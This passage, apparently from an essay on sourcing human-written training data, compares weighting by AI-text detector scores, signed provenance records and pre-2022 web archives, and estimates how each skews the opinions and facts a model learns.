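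There is a good theoretical reason to use weights. If q were exactly right for every text, and b were 1, then weighting by 1 − q would reproduce the human distribution, because

P(x)·(1 − q(x)) = h·X(x)

where P is the mixed distribution and X the human one. This holds even if the detector can't classify any single text with confidence. But a real detector responds mostly to style. Two texts with the same style and opposite opinions get the same weight, so synthetic opinions in a human-sounding style stay in the data at full strength. Drayson and colleagues measured prediction and variety, not opinions, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in pretraining, with larger models or with a human share as low as 5%.

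Their results also come from a detector trained for the purpose. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which concerns removing text on chosen subjects, found that randomly flipping some of the labels a filter learns from made filtering substantially worse.

### Records of who wrote what

A record made when a text is written removes the need to guess its origin from its style. A platform might log keystrokes, or a publisher might attach a cryptographically signed record showing who produced the text and with which tools. Such signatures don't get easier to forge as models improve, even though synthetic text gets harder to detect.

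A signature can show that a text came from a certain newspaper or account and hasn't been changed since, but it can't show that the journalist didn't paste in a chatbot's answer. Keystroke logs are better evidence that a person wrote the text, though someone can retype a chatbot's answer. Records are also easy to lose. The first step of a web pipeline keeps only the main text of a page, so a signature in the page's code would be lost unless developers changed their extraction tools to keep it.

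Signed text wouldn't be a random sample of human writing either. Newspapers and universities would probably adopt signatures before hobbyists did, and people who post anonymously have good reasons not to sign. A developer who trained only on signed text might have an h close to 1 but a dataset full of institutional prose. It would be safer to use the signed text to check detectors and to estimate how biased the unsigned text is, as with any trusted sample.

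### Old archives and changing values

The simplest way to get human text is to use pages saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Such pages are plentiful. Mohri and colleagues describe an archive that holds 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. Selecting pages by date avoids the uneven errors of an AI-text detector, but not those of a quality filter.

The archive's disadvantage grows every year. If approval of something rises by one point a year and the typical page in the archive dates from 2018, the archive understates approval by 8 points in 2026. A current dataset whose synthetic text differs from human opinion by 10 points would be off by 1.6 points if filtered to 84% human text and by 4.9 points if filtered to 51%, so the archive is worse in both cases. If opinion on a question hasn't moved, the archive has no such error and is the better choice.

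New crawls also contain old text, because outdated text stays online. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) measures this for facts. Of 1,764 official corrections to French and Italian versions of EU law, at least 124 were for mistakes that still appeared on pages in a web dataset. The paper also reports 60 mistakes in Internet standards that were still copied on pages crawled more than a month after someone reported them. The corrected wording appeared on a later page in only 2 of those 60 cases. Outdated attitudes are harder to find, because nobody issues official corrections when public opinion changes.

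Filtering for human origin makes this worse, since most synthetic text is recent and removing it leaves data that is older on average. If half of the pages in a crawl are old and entirely human-written, and the other half are new and half of those are synthetic, then filtering with a perfect detector reduces the share of new pages from a half to a third. Giving the remaining new pages more weight would correct the balance, but few pages have the reliable dates this requires.
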